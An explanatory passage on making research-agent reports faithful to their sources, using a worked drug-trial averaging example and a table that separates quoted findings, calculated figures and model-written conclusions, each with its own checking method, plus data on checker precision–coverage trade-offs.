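Some claims can't be tied to a quotation. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020) describes an early system that wrote answers from retrieved documents. On one set of questions, when none of the documents contained the answer, the system was right 11.8% of the time, while a system that could only extract would have scored zero. Some of those correct answers may have come from clues in the documents and others from training, so their correctness doesn't show that they were faithful.

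The painkiller reports contain no sentence that compares the trials, adds up their patients or says what they show together. Suppose a reader asks how much pain fell in adults overall. Weighted by the number of patients, the answer is

(200 × 30 + 400 × 10) / 600 = 16.7%

None of the reports contains that number. A quotation system could list the two adult results and leave the reader to do the calculation, or quote one of them and give the wrong answer. A string search of the reports would reject the correct figure and accept "30%".

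### Building a research agent

These results suggest that an agent should handle quotations, calculations and conclusions in different ways. No study has tested the whole arrangement below, but each part follows from evidence on where errors arise.

| Kind of statement | Example | How to produce it | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding from one source | "In 400 adults, pain fell by 10%" | Copy it, with its context | Search for the quotation and read around it |
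| Total, average or comparison | "Across both adult trials, pain fell by an average of 16.7%" | Calculate it from recorded numbers | Match each number to its quotation and repeat the calculation |
| Conclusion | "The drug helped adults but not children" | Have a model write it | Compare the whole sentence with all the reports together |

The agent should read one trial report at a time and record the patients, the result and the quotation together. In AI-Q and MS-Agent, steps that worked on a single page made few mistakes. Keeping a trial's details in one record also prevents many false pairings before the agent merges sources. The agent should pass the quotations to the agent that writes the final report, so that the writing agent doesn't depend on a paraphrase.

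A program should do the arithmetic, but it can't correct a wrong input. If the agent recorded the 30% under trial C and the 10% under trial A, the same formula would give 23.3%, and the calculation would look just as sound. The report should therefore show the numbers used to calculate an average and link each one to its source.

A program can calculate the average with or without the children, but someone also has to decide whether the trials are similar enough to combine, which is a medical question.

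Conclusions need the most checking because neither a string search nor a formula can confirm them. The checker should compare the whole sentence with every passage it cites, then look through the other sources for evidence against it. An agent that writes several drafts can also keep the one that best matches the balance of the evidence, as DeYoung and colleagues did with film reviews.

Deleting every sentence that fails a checker makes a report look more accurate but can leave it less useful. In Guan's test, the checker raised the citation precision of ordinary summaries from 59% to 64%, but their coverage score fell from 0.66 to 0.49. Developers should measure both precision and coverage, and use a checker unrelated to the model or metric that produces the final score.

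CAMS needed about 75 seconds per summary, compared with 10 for an ordinary one, and cost eight times as much. It also saved readers 22 seconds on each claim they checked, so checking about three claims makes up for the extra minute, while a reader who checks none saves no time.
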